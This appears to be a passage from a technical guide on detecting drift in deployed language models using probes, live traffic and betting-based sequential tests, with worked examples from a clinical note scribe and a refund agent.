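A team can monitor a model's replies to fixed test prompts, called probes, or to live user traffic. Probes keep the inputs constant, so a change in the replies must come from the model or the system around it. Live traffic includes requests that nobody thought to test, but a change in users can look like a change in the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists retrieval systems, tools, user feedback and refusal policies as further sources of drift.

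In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitored an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. After the update, the drafts were more concise, and doctors made fewer edits to restructure them or remove unnecessary text.

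A team that saw only the fall in edits could not have told whether the drafts had improved or doctors had stopped checking them carefully. In this case, the researchers also knew the date of the update, and many rheumatologists said it had improved the notes.

Running both kinds of monitor helps narrow down the cause of a change. If replies to the probes and to live requests both change, the model or service has probably changed. If only the live replies change, the cause may be the users, or a model change that the probes don't cover. The team can then compare similar requests to help tell which. In the earlier postal-strike example, the lookup rate for each type of ticket stayed the same, so separate monitors for the two types would have raised only their usual false alarms.

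Li uses the same logic to determine whether a falling score comes from the product or from the judge. The items people have already marked never change, so a change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. In one experiment, Li made the judge harsher but left the product unchanged. With 200 marked items and one re-scored after every fifth product output, the method attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 marked items and one re-scored after every twentieth output, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor raised its alarm first.

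### Monitoring many features

A team may want to monitor lookups, length, cost and refusals, each for several types of request. The Bonferroni correction for betting tests multiplies the threshold by the number of features. With 30 features at the 5% level, each feature's test must reach a wealth of 600 instead of 20. Since wealth grows exponentially after a change, the delay grows much less than the threshold. For the refund agent's lookups, the delay rises from about 35 rounds to about 73.

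Raising an alarm when the average wealth of the 30 tests reaches 20 is at least as fast as waiting for one test to reach 600, because one test at 600 brings the average to at least 20. The average can reach 20 sooner if several features have changed. Shin and colleagues show that averages of monitors that start new bets are also valid. An alarm from the average doesn't show which feature changed, so a team that needs to know should also keep the separate thresholds.

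Testing each part of the data separately can be useful even though it requires a correction for multiple tests. Li monitored five quality scores for each of six topics, so there were 30 tests and the threshold was 300 at the 10% level. When quality fell mildly on one topic, the separate tests detected the drop, but tests that pooled all the topics never did.

Zhou and colleagues instead let the gambler learn which features to bet on. Their fastest monitor for a change in restaurant reviews used a language model to propose yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. The share that did had risen from 52% to 88%. This monitor detected the change sooner than one that was given the right topic but measured it by similarity to a few example texts. The method compares each new text with a stored sample from before the change. Its false-alarm guarantee is exact only as that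 sample becomes very large, though 30 stored texts were enough in their experiments.

### Using an alarm to choose the next test

A team can run a cheap, sensitive monitor continuously to detect small changes, then follow each alarm with a pass-rate test on the inputs where behaviour changed to check whether the change matters. *RADE* similarly recommends pairing its drift measure with task-specific checks of correctness.

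Li's system increases its checking gradually. It applies a cheap judge to every output and an expensive one to a random sample, and the sampling probability rises with the wealth $W$:

$$\text{sampling probability} = \pi_0 + (1-\pi_0)\,\min\!\left(\frac{W}{\text{threshold}},\,1\right).$$

With a minimum $\pi_0$ of 10%, the probability of using the expensive judge rises to 55% when the wealth is halfway to the threshold. Varying the probability this way cost 21–28% as much as using the expensive judge on every output, compared with 43% for a fixed sample of 30%. But it took longer to detect changes, and for the faintest drift it did no better than a fixed sample of the same cost.

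If the refund agent triggers an alarm about lookups, that is a reason to test it on tickets with made-up order numbers. The old version would wrongly pay 10% of these and the new one 40%, so a one-sided pass-rate test would have 80% power with about 23 runs of each version. Counting false payments on ordinary tickets, 1% of which are fraudulent, would take about 3,400 runs of each version for the same power.

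The follow-up test also reduces the number of false alarms that reach engineers. If the monitor gives a false alarm every 30 days on average, and each triggers a follow-up test at the 5% level, engineers will receive a false report about once every 600 days. The follow-up needs fresh runs, like any check prompted by something odd in the data. The team should also keep a record of alarms that the follow-up does not confirm, because they may still point to a real problem. For example, even if the refund agent handled the made-up orders correctly, the fall in lookups could still cause harm on other tickets, such as those where the customer has already received a refund.
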